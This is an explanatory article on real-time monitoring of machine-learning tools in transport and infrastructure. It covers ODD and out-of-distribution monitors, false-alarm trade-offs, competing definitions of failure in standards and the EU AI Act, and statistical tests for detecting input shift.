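# Real-time monitoring of AI systems in transport and infrastructure: what it can detect and how failure is defined

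## What is monitored and how a monitor works

Runtime monitoring means checking, while an AI system is in use, whether it still does what its designers intended. It matters most for machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Testers can try such software on many thousands of examples before release, but not on everything it will meet on a railway or road, where conditions keep changing. Operators can therefore add a monitor, a second component that runs alongside the AI and raises an alarm, rejects an output or triggers a fallback when it finds signs of trouble.

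In this field, "AI monitoring" can refer to AI that monitors infrastructure or to a program that monitors the AI. We call the first a tool, such as a camera system that looks for cracks in a tunnel wall, and the second a monitor, such as a program that checks whether the camera system still finds the cracks. Tools are common and get most of the press coverage.

### The tools in use

Inspection tools search images or laser scans for defects. Swiss Federal Railways runs two diagnostic trains that film the track at up to 120 km/h, and software examines the images. According to Le News' *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026), which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the trains cover about 2,000 km of track a month and find as many as 1,500 defects, most of them minor. The figure of 1,500 does not include defects the system missed. The railway began trying AI about ten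 years ago, but the early versions made too many errors. Today's software recognises particular defects on particular parts of the track. It will not detect a damaged overhead-line mast, so the railway still needs human inspectors.

Other railways use fixed cameras to photograph passing trains. The American freight railway Norfolk Southern and the Georgia Tech Research Institute built trackside portals that photograph every side of trains moving at up to 60 miles per hour and check the images for mechanical defects, according to Georgia Tech's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024). Indian Railways is testing six similar units on freight stock, which give an alert when a part is hanging, loose or missing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian Railways boosts safety, efficiency with advanced AI/ML systems*. For structures, researchers at EPFL,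 the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, trained a model on hundreds of images to sort pictures of concrete walls by whether they show cracks.

Roads are monitored in the same way. An executive of the Indian consultancy Rodic told the newspaper Financial Express that a laser-scanning project in Mumbai covers 2,400 km of road, and that a programme in Bihar had logged more than 519,000 inspections and 216,000 defects, with 85% closed within the prescribed time. These are the company's own figures and, as the newspaper points out, they do not establish how much the AI improved the roads.

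Incident detection software reads camera feeds or signals from wire loops in the road surface and alerts a control room. *Video Automatic Incident Detection (VAID)*, a chapter of the World Road Association (PIARC) tunnel manual, says such software can look for stopped vehicles, smoke, flames, pedestrians, debris and traffic going the wrong way. PIARC's *Road Network Operations* manual notes that automatic detection often takes only a few seconds and covers more video streams than a person can.

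Many of the tools used in power and water make forecasts or control equipment, and don't use cameras. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so grid operators schedule power stations using forecasts made hours or days ahead. Forecasting models base these on the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. Water companies can use similar forecasts to decide when to fill reservoirs, and some control software also sets the pumps.

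Automated vehicles and construction machines act directly on their surroundings. In a driverless car, some models locate other road users, others predict where they will go, and a planner picks a path. Haul trucks and bulldozers use related software to steer or to hold a blade at the right height. AI can also be used in lower-level control. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a physical sensor. The motor controller uses that estimate to regulate speed and torque.

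### Signal, reference, threshold, response

A monitor can check a tool's inputs, such as the brightness of a picture, or the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. It can also check the outputs and catch, for example, a vehicle detector that reports a lorry in one frame, loses it in the next and finds it again. Or it can use outcomes that become known later, such as the metered demand for the hour that a model forecast.

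A monitor needs a reference to compare the signal against. This can be a written rule (such as a minimum image brightness), a statistical profile of the training data, or the true answer once it is known. It can also be a second model that does the same job, which Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call an auxiliary model in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. If the two models disagree, one of them is probably wrong. But two models with the same training data may make the same mistake, and the comparison would then miss it. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) make it a design rule that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the AI it checks.

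The threshold is the distance from the reference at which the monitor acts. It can be set by rarity, so that the monitor flags whatever falls among the most extreme 1% of the training data, or by the consequences of an error. Scholz and colleagues used consequences. They simulated errors in the rotor angle and measured the effect on the motor's speed, with limits of a 2% speed deviation and a persistence of 10 milliseconds. They then set the acceptable angle error at 3 degrees either way, which they describe as conservative. The two methods can disagree because a very rare input may be harmless, while the model may be weak on a common one.

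The last part is the response. In Kaakai and Raffi's scheme, a controller uses the AI's output and the monitor's verdict to compute a "safe output", which may be the AI's answer unchanged, the answer of a simpler backup, or a command to stop. In a car, according to Scholz and colleagues, several levels can respond: the AI component flags a strange input, the surrounding system switches to a rule-based controller, and a vehicle-level manager moves the whole car into a safe mode. In a traffic control room, a person usually responds, checking the camera picture before calling an ambulance.

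### A worked case, and the operational design domain

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use three monitors to check a model that finds the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. The same arrangement would suit a train camera just as well.

The first monitor checks the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system should work. The term comes from the car industry, and the EU's aviation safety agency has adopted it for AI components. In rough terms, the runway finder's ODD requires a runway with the usual painted markings, fully visible in the picture, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within set limits of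 roll, pitch and yaw. Only one runway fits this description at a time. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, with these ranges and rejects the picture if any value lies outside them.

Dario and colleagues checked a ready-made training set of 12,212 synthetic images against the ODD's position and attitude limits and discarded all but the 7,868 (64%) that fell within them. The images have no weather data, so the monitor cannot check the ODD's clause about fog and accepts an approach in thick fog if the aircraft's position and attitude are within limits.

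The second monitor might catch the fog because it analyzes the image itself. It checks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. For every training image, the researchers compute brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the image values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to the spread of each property and cut off the extremes to define a normal range. A new image counts as OOD if any of the four properties falls outside its range. The method is simple, and its maximum false-alarm rate can be calculated in advance. If each check excludes 1% of normal images, the four together can reject up to 4%.

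The runway model runs only after these two checks. The third monitor uses the model's internal values to look for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, which this particular model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. During development, the researchers collect the internal values from correct detections, sort them into groups and draw a box around each group by recording the lowest and highest values along every dimension. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the values fall outside every box.

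### What "real time" means

Engineers call a system real-time if its answer arrives while there is still time to act on it. The time available depends on the task.

The deadline for a single output ranges from milliseconds to seconds. The motor controller's 10 milliseconds is near the short end, while a tunnel operator who wants to close a tube before more cars drive into the smoke has seconds. Train inspection allows more time. The Norfolk Southern portals deliver their analysis within minutes of a train's passage, which Georgia Tech can fairly describe as immediate because a worn component seldom needs a response within a second. A monitor meant to stop a bad output must work within the same deadline as the tool.

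Many problems show only across a series of outputs. Kaakai and Raffi observe that machine-learning models seldom exceed 99% accuracy. At that rate, a camera model processing 30 images a second would make a mistake about every three seconds. In their industrial experience, a single mistake rarely causes harm, because designers ensure that no one component can bring the system down. A run of mistakes is more dangerous, because something else may fail while it lasts. Kaakai and Raffi therefore want monitors to check a short stretch of recent outputs, for instance for oscillation, and to project the trend forward. Their published results cover only the check on the present moment.

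For infrastructure the useful window is often longer, from hours to weeks. The monitor compares recent data as a whole with a reference period. One common measure in the studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two curves. It is 0 if the two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. A monitor can also use a cruder measure, such as the number of defects found per kilometre. At the top rate in the Le News article, the Swiss trains find about three defects for every four kilometres. If that rate halved for a fortnight, the track might have improved, the season might have changed, or the software might be missing defects. At this scale, "real time" means that the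 alarm comes before anyone uses the results for the next maintenance plan.

Monitoring across a fleet or a network works on a scale of months. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 km. A vehicle that drives 200 km a day will have it about once in 500 days, too rarely for anyone to learn much from that vehicle's log. A fleet of 500 such vehicles will have it about once a day. Kaakai and Raffi assign this slower work to a separate offline function, which collects operating data, checks for drift and adjusts the settings of the fast monitor. Even if data arrive continuously, the alarm comes long after the first bad output and can only prompt later changes, such as a new model version, a narrower ODD or withdrawal from service.

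### Drift, degradation and unsafe output

Drift, which people often confuse with degradation, is a change after deployment in the inputs that a system receives or in the correct answers to them. For a model that forecasts electricity demand, a heatwave hotter than any in its training data is a change in the inputs, called data drift. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, if thousands of households install solar panels, the model receives the same inputs for a sunny noon in June as it did before, but demand on the grid is now lower.

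Degradation is a fall in how often the outputs are right, whatever the cause. If an engineer compresses a track-inspection model to fit a smaller computer, and it then finds seven in ten loose fasteners instead of nine, there is degradation without drift, because the track and the pictures are the same as before. Drift without degradation also happens, for example when a railway lays a new type of sleeper and the model's outputs are right as often as before.

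An unsafe output is a single output that could lead to harm if the system acted on it. For example, a pump controller produces an unsafe output when it commands a speed that would burst a water main, even if its long-run accuracy is excellent and nothing in the network has changed. Standards and laws differ on which of these events count as failures.

### Alarms, right and wrong

Scoring a monitor requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which is often unavailable when the monitor has to decide. For a demand forecast, meters provide it as soon as the hour is over. For a crack detector, it is available only if someone inspects the site, and people tend to inspect where the detector reported a crack, so the cracks it misses can stay hidden for years.

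Suppose, though, that it is available. An inspection model examines 10,000 pictures and is wrong on 100 of them. Take "failure" to mean a wrong output. The numbers are invented:

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises alarm | 80 | 495 (false alarms) | 575 |
| Monitor stays silent | 20 (missed failures) | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 80% of the failures, a share called its recall, and raises false alarms on 5% of the good outputs. Because good outputs far outnumber failures, 495 of its 575 alarms are false. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 14%. A more sensitive threshold that caught 95% of the failures and flagged 15% of the good outputs would raise 1,580 alarms, and precision would drop to 6%.

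A false alarm from the monitor differs from a false alarm from the tool it monitors. If a tunnel camera system reports smoke where there is none, the tool has raised a false alarm, and a monitor that flags the report is correct.

Measured values can look much better than those in the table. Kaakai and Raffi's monitor guards a model that judges welds in a Renault car-parts plant, and raises an alarm when a picture is too dark, too bright or too blurred. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, tested it on 11,000 images and found recall between 0.90 and 1.0 and precision between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the type of disturbance. Between a fifth and a third of the alarms were therefore false. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the picture was clearly disturbed, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld. Precision also depends on the share of disturbed pictures in the test, and would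 probably be lower on a production line where they are rare.

Each additional check adds false alarms. PIARC advises tunnel operators to switch on only the strictly necessary event types in their detection tools, because each type has its own rate of false alarms.

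## How standards, laws and engineers define failure

In July 2026 a track inspection system on a London North Eastern Railway train in Britain reported a possible rail defect in an image that showed a snake crossing the track. Railway Pro's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* treated the alert as a false positive. Network Rail, which manages the track and receives the alerts, said that flagging the image was standard practice and not necessarily an error.

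LNER uses two AI inspection systems, according to its *Keeping customers moving* (2026). One monitors the overhead wires from the train roof. The other, Automated Intelligent Video Review (AIVR), films the track from underneath two trains and covers most of a network of nearly 1,000 miles every week. The snake alert, which caused no disruption, presumably came from AIVR, since the other system points upwards. AIVR has also found real faults. Earlier in the year it detected a minor one near Retford, which engineers repaired overnight without delaying a train.

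Anyone building a monitor for such a system has to decide whether the snake alert was a failure before choosing a signal or a threshold. The monitor should have caught the alert if it was a failure, but flagging it otherwise would have been a false alarm by the monitor. Engineers and lawmakers use at least five definitions of failure, and the snake alert meets only some of them.

### Departure from correct service

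*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard reference for terminology in computing. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, meaning service that does what the system is for. A system can fail by violating its written specification, or while meeting it if the specification describes the system's purpose badly.

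Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a failure from the faults and errors that lead to it. A fault is the known or suspected cause of an error, which is a wrong internal state. A fault produces an error when it becomes active, and the error causes a failure only if it reaches the point where a user receives the service. Many errors never get that far, because another component corrects them or nothing uses the wrong value.

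Suppose oil is smeared on the lens of a track camera. The smear is a fault, which is dormant while the camera is off. When the camera runs, the pictures blur and the model that inspects them computes the wrong internal values, which is an error. If the model then reports a damaged rail clamp as sound, the model has failed. The model is part of a larger maintenance system, and its failure is a fault in that system. This fault causes an error in the defect register, which now lists the clamp as sound. The maintenance system fails if the clamp stays in place as a result. If a track worker notices the damage first, the error does not lead to that failure.

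A monitor can check any link in this chain. Checking the lens gives the earliest warning, but it also raises alarms for many smears that would never have changed an output. A monitor that checks the outputs avoids those needless alarms but detects a problem only after the model has failed.

Whether the snake alert was a failure depends on what AIVR is for and what we count as part of the system. If AIVR's job is to report rail defects, the alert departed from correct service. If its job is to show a person any picture in which the rail looks abnormal, the service was correct, and Network Rail's comment fits that reading. If we count the person who looked at the picture as part of the system, the railway got the right answer whichever job AIVR has.

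Avižienis and colleagues also grade failures by their consequences. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if it is orders of magnitude larger. On this scale, the snake incident was minor at most. They say a system has a dependability failure when it fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. Someone must choose the acceptable level, and a strict choice can be expensive. The Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project, started with a limit of three seconds of complete outage per year, which its new contract in 1994 raised to five minutes.

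This definition works at any scale, from a logic gate to a railway, and shows engineers where a monitor could go. However, developers often use machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. If someone could write rules describing how every cracked rail looks in a photograph, a programmer could code them and nobody would need to train a model. Avižienis and colleagues allow for inadequate specifications, so a missed crack is still a failure even if no document describes that kind of crack. But a monitor cannot compare an output with an intention that nobody wrote down. In practice, developers often settle for a statistical requirement, such as finding 90% of cracks above a certain length, and a single missed crack does not breach it.

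### Safe and dangerous failures

Engineers who build protective equipment divide failures further, using IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. A dangerous failure stops a safety function from working when it is needed, as when a gas detector doesn't sound an alarm during a leak. A safe failure triggers the function needlessly, as when the detector shuts down a plant that has no leak. Either kind is classed as detected if the equipment's automatic self-tests reveal it, and undetected otherwise. Dangerous undetected failures are the worst, because they go unnoticed until a technician tests the device by hand or a real leak occurs.

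For a single device, engineers estimate the average probability that it will fail when needed as

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda_{DU}\,T}{2}$$

where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between manual tests. The division by two is there because a failure that occurs at a random moment has, on average, half the interval left to run. Take a detector with two dangerous failures per million hours, of which the self-tests reveal 90%. That leaves 0.2 per million hours undetected. With a manual test once a year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0009, which would meet the numerical target for the second-highest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. Testing twice as often would halve it.

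The track inspection cases fit these classes. If we treat the inspection as a safety function, the snake alert is a safe failure and a missed crack is a dangerous undetected one. But the formula doesn't fit learned models, because it describes a device that works until some part fails at a random time. A model that misses one crack in ten has no such part. It will normally make the same mistake if it is shown the same picture again, and its self-tests will pass each time. Its probability of failure is 0.1 whether technicians test it once a year or once an hour. IEC 61508 calls flaws built into a design, including software bugs, systematic. It addresses them through disciplined development against a specification, which a learned model lacks. The software tables in the 2010 edition mark the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at all but the lowest integrity level.

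One of the standard's measures can even reward a worse model. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures and λ_DD the rate of dangerous detected ones. Suppose an inspection model raises 60 false alerts, which count as safe failures, and misses 40 cracks, and a monitor catches 30 of the misses. The safe failure fraction is 90 out of 100, or 90%. If a new version raises 120 false alerts and misses the same 40 cracks, and the monitor still catches 30, the fraction rises to 150 out of 160, or 94%. The word "safe" is also doubtful for anything that moves, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

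Newer documents are meant to fill the gap. In January 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that offers guidance but sets no requirements. They have since been drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn that guidance into requirements. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to road vehicles and covers measures during operation as well as design. It does not cover railways or power networks. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO has to review within a few years.

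### Operation outside the design domain

In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks designers to state the operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component and to monitor whether the inputs stay inside it. Leaving the ODD is therefore a measurable event for a monitor to detect, although the guidance doesn't use the word "failure" for it.

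EASA's guidance covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. For example, a track camera's ODD may include night running, with night pictures making up a tenth of its training data. If a new timetable moves most of its runs to the night, every picture is still within range, but the mix has changed and the measured accuracy may no longer hold.

The guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA started turning it into rules by publishing proposed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" for comment (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07).

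An ODD monitor needs no ground truth and can act before the model produces an output, which no other definition here allows. It also makes responsibility fairly clear, because the designer vouches for the system within the stated conditions and the operator has to keep it within them. Its weakness is that the limits of the ODD don't match the limits of the model's ability. A model can make mistakes in perfect conditions and still be right in bad ones, and controlled tests are needed to measure how often this happens. The designer can also reduce the number of failures on paper by defining the ODD so narrowly that almost any mistake happens outside it.

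A plausible ODD for a track camera would set limits on speed, light, weather and camera height. The snake's presence breached none of these limits, so by this definition nothing failed. The answer changes if the ODD also requires a clear view of the rail, because the snake hid some of the steel. The right response would then be to mark that short stretch as uninspected and look again. Discarding the picture would leave the steel under the snake unchecked, so the system's referral of the picture to a person is defensible.

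### A hazard with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that looking for failed components misses many accidents. Her model in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as the result of controls that do not enforce a system's safety constraints. Engineers using STAMP try to prevent hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough.

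One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded, as such sensors do. The software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. No part had broken, and the software met its written requirements.

Analysts who use STAMP list the commands that keep a system safe and look for four ways each could go wrong. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. On a railway, one such command is the order to slow trains over a damaged rail. If an inspection model detects the damage but the order goes out a week later, the hazard remains for that week even though the model worked correctly.

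ISO 21448, a 2022 road vehicle standard, covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies", where equipment works as built but what it does isn't good enough for the situation. A situation that exposes the weakness, such as low sun in front of a camera, is called a triggering condition. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Field monitoring matters here mainly because it finds hazardous scenarios that nobody had thought of.

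The snake alert created no hazard, but many such alerts could. If engineers walk out to check each one, they spend more time near moving trains. If reviewers fall behind, trains can keep running over a real defect while its alert waits for review. A monitor built on this definition would measure the age of the oldest unreviewed alert, or the number of days since each stretch of track last had a valid inspection. It would need more than the model's pictures and outputs to calculate either number.

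Of the five definitions, this one comes closest to what people worry about, and it can catch problems that no test of the model would show. It is also the hardest to score. The list of hazards depends on the analysts and where they draw the system's boundary, and two competent teams can produce different lists. Almost any event can contribute to a hazard if the surroundings are bad enough, so somebody has to decide which events should trigger an alarm. Aviation authorities partly address this by grading hazards by severity.

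### Breach of a safety performance indicator

A system that makes thousands of judgements a day is certain to get a few wrong, so it may make more sense to monitor how often this happens. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, does this with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting, ties each indicator to the safety case, the written argument that a product is safe enough to use. Each indicator is a measured rate with a limit chosen so that a breach casts doubt on a particular claim in that argument.

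Suppose a railway's safety case claims that camera inspection finds at least 95% of the cracks that ultrasonic testing later confirms. The indicator is the share of confirmed cracks that the camera missed, and its limit is 5%. If the share exceeds 5%, the railway has been relying on a claim that may be false, even if no part has broken and no accident has happened. A good indicator therefore shows when a safety claim may be false, whereas people may not know how to respond to a change in an ordinary performance figure such as average accuracy.

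The snake adds one false alert to the count. Whether that matters depends on the claim in the safety case. If the claim relies on reviewers being able to check every alert within a day, there should be a limit on the number of alerts, and one more is very unlikely to exceed it.

This definition suits imperfect models better than the others do, and it lets a monitor raise an alarm before anyone is hurt. But the company that writes the safety case also sets the limits, and it can set loose ones. An event that no claim covers will not change any indicator. Small samples can also cause false alarms. Suppose ultrasonic tests confirm 40 cracks in a month and the camera's true miss rate is 5%, exactly the permitted share. The camera will miss two of the 40 on average, but by chance it will miss three or more, and so breach the limit, in about 32% of months. Pooling several months gives a steadier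 figure but delays the alarm.

### Harm, and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "incident" itself, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledges in its draft guidance on reporting.

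Two duties matter for monitoring, and both fall on the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lives, and to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements, whether or not any harm has occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026, a provider has to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a full one.

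The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This is a good reason to keep every old version and its logs if engineers retrain the model every few weeks.

The two-day rule will probably apply to fewer infrastructure events than its wording suggests. Power and train services are usually restored, so many severe disruptions are arguably not irreversible. Article 73(9) also limits AI Act reporting to breaches of fundamental rights for providers of certain high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The Commission's draft guidance would apply this to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Mondaq's *The European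 Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* describes the same treatment for energy and water operators, which must report disruptions of essential services within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A blackout that began with a faulty AI tool might therefore be reported as an energy incident and never appear in the AI Act's records. However, Article 73(9) depends on the provider's duties, and a software firm that sells a tool to a grid operator may have no equivalent duties of its own.

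The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance. The Commission published its draft that September and does not appear to have issued a final version.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For infrastructure, that list covers safety components used in managing road traffic and critical digital networks and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Public authorities run many such systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the compliance deadline for high-risk systems intended for them, which matters for those already in use when the new rules start.

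Railways are not in Annex III. The Act lists EU rail law in section B of Annex I, alongside the laws on cars and aircraft, and its requirements will apply to these products only through later rules for each sector. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the other postponed date, 2 August 2028, applies to products under section A of that annex, so it does not directly apply to railways either.

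Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the term "safety component", which the July amendment narrowed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that functions that serve only efficiency or convenience no longer count. Software that times traffic lights to shorten queues may well no longer qualify, but software that warns of a car driving the wrong way through a tunnel probably still does. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems are still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

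The best argument for defining failure by harm is that a company can adjust an ODD or a limit so that an event no longer counts as a failure, but it cannot easily do this with a death or a burst main. Regulators also need events they can count across companies. However, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that it is hard to judge consistently when an incident is serious enough. For a monitor, the bigger problem is timing, because an event meets the definition only after the harm has occurred, when it is too late to prevent it.

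The snake harmed nobody, so the event would not be a serious incident under the Act, which does not apply to Britain's railways in any case. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, planned to clarify by the end of September 2026 what it expects of AI, according to its *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*.

### A missed crack

In an invented case of the opposite kind, an inspection train films a rail with a 30 mm crack in clear daylight and at a permitted speed, but the model does not flag the crack. Trains run over the rail for four weeks until an ultrasonic test train finds the crack, and a crew replaces the rail overnight.

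The model failed on the day of the pass by the standard of correct service, because its purpose is to find cracks. Under IEC 61508, the failure was dangerous and stayed undetected for four weeks. But if the written requirement is only to find 90% of cracks above 20 mm, the model may still comply fully, and showing otherwise would require results from many more cracks.

The ODD monitor raised no alert, which was correct by its own definition because the light, speed and view were all within limits. An out-of-model-scope monitor might have detected the miss when it happened, but only if the model's internal values looked unusual.

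A cracked rail that carries trains without anyone knowing is a hazard from the moment the crack is big enough for the rail to break under load. An analyst using STAMP would ask why four weeks passed before the ultrasonic test. Perhaps the planners had scheduled fewer ultrasonic runs because they trusted the camera. If so, that decision would matter more than the single miss, and no check on the model would have revealed it.

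For the safety performance indicator, the ultrasonic result adds one missed crack to the month's total. Two misses out of 40 put the rate at the 5% limit, which requires no action, but after a third the railway has to re-examine its claim about camera inspection.

No harm occurred, so there was no serious incident under the AI Act. If the rail had broken and killed a passenger, and the missed crack had contributed to the death, the event would have met the Act's definition, which includes incidents that lead to death indirectly. It would still not have counted as an exit from the operational design domain (ODD).

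The table shows what a monitor for track inspection would watch under each definition and when it could first have raised an alarm about the crack.

| Failure means | What the monitor watches | Earliest alarm for the missed crack |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from correct service | Outputs against the specification or later inspections; lens condition and internal values as early signs | The day of the pass, if the internal values look unusual; otherwise the ultrasonic test |
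| Operation outside the ODD | Speed, light, weather, camera position and the mix of inputs | Never |
| Hazard at system level | Days since the last valid inspection by each method; age of the oldest unreviewed alert | The day an ultrasonic test becomes overdue |
| Breach of a safety performance indicator | Share of confirmed cracks that the camera missed, against its limit | The end of a month with too many misses |
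| Harm | Deaths, injuries, damage and lasting disruption with a link to the AI | After the rail breaks |

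## What can be inferred without the correct answers

In the missed-crack example, the railway learned of the miss only when an ultrasonic train found the crack four weeks later. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the inputs a system receives in use are necessarily unlabelled, meaning they come without correct answers. Monitors therefore rely on surrogates, quantities that tend to change when accuracy falls. Statistical theory sets limits on what surrogates can reveal, some of which hold however good the monitor is. "Failure" here means a wrong output.

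### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a picture of a rail, and y the correct answer, "crack" or "no crack". The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of picture and answer occurs. It splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

P(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given picture shows a crack. P(y) is the share of pictures that show a crack, and P(x | y) describes what cracked and uncracked rails look like.

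In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, as when a new timetable moves most inspection runs to the night. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same, as when a hard winter cracks more rails without changing how cracks look. Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y | x), and it is called pure when P(x) doesn't change. Label shift also alters P(y | x), since a dark line is more likely to be a crack when cracks are common, but a statistician who knows that only P(y) has changed can work out the change from the new pictures.

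Suppose a railway must repair cracks at least 3 mm wide, and a new maintenance rule lowers the limit to 2 mm. Out of 10,000 pictures, 200 show a crack at least 3 mm wide and 150 show one between 2 and 3 mm. The detector flags 190 of the wider cracks and, as designed, none of the narrower ones. It therefore finds 95% of the cracks that need repair under the old rule but only 54% (190 of 350) under the new one, although the track, camera and software are the same.

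No monitor that uses only the pictures can detect this, however sophisticated it is or however much data it has. Such a monitor calculates a number from each picture and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. The pictures have the same distribution before and after the rule change, so the numbers do too, and a monitor that flagged 1% of pictures under the old rule will flag 1% under the new one. The same is true of monitors that use the detector's confidence, its internal values or its disagreement with a second model, because these all depend only on the picture.

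The railway knows about this change because it made the rule, and it can retest the detector on the day the rule takes effect. The railway would find it harder to notice a supplier's switch to a steel in which a 2 mm crack looks the same but grows faster.

### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

Monitors can detect changes in P(x). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, introduced earlier as the largest gap between two cumulative curves, becomes a test once it has a threshold. With n reference values and m recent ones, the test reports a shift if

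$$D > c\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{n\,m}}$$

where c is about 1.36 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. Take the brightness of 1,000 reference pictures and 500 recent ones. The threshold is then 0.074. If 40% of the reference pictures and 50% of the recent ones are darker than some level, D is at least 0.10 and the test reports a shift.

The test compares one number at a time. For whole pictures, engineers can test several properties separately, with a stricter threshold for each, or use a measure such as maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares the similarity of pictures within each sample with their similarity across the two samples.

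The test also flags harmless drift, especially with large samples. With 100,000 pictures on each side, the threshold drops to 0.006, so a difference of less than one percentage point can set off the alarm even if the detector is as accurate as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for this kind of false positive. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but successive frames from a moving train are not. 500 such frames may contain only as much information as 50 independent pictures, and the actual false-alarm rate can be far above 5%.

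Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that developers could check a monitor by testing whether it flags artificially altered data as out-of-distribution. This takes much less work than collecting correct answers, but a monitor can pass the test by flagging blurred images that the detector still handles well.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests avoid this by letting evidence accumulate. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

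$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

Here x_t is the day's deviation from normal, in standard deviations (the usual size of day-to-day variation). Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum never falls below zero. The limit h sets how much evidence an alarm requires.

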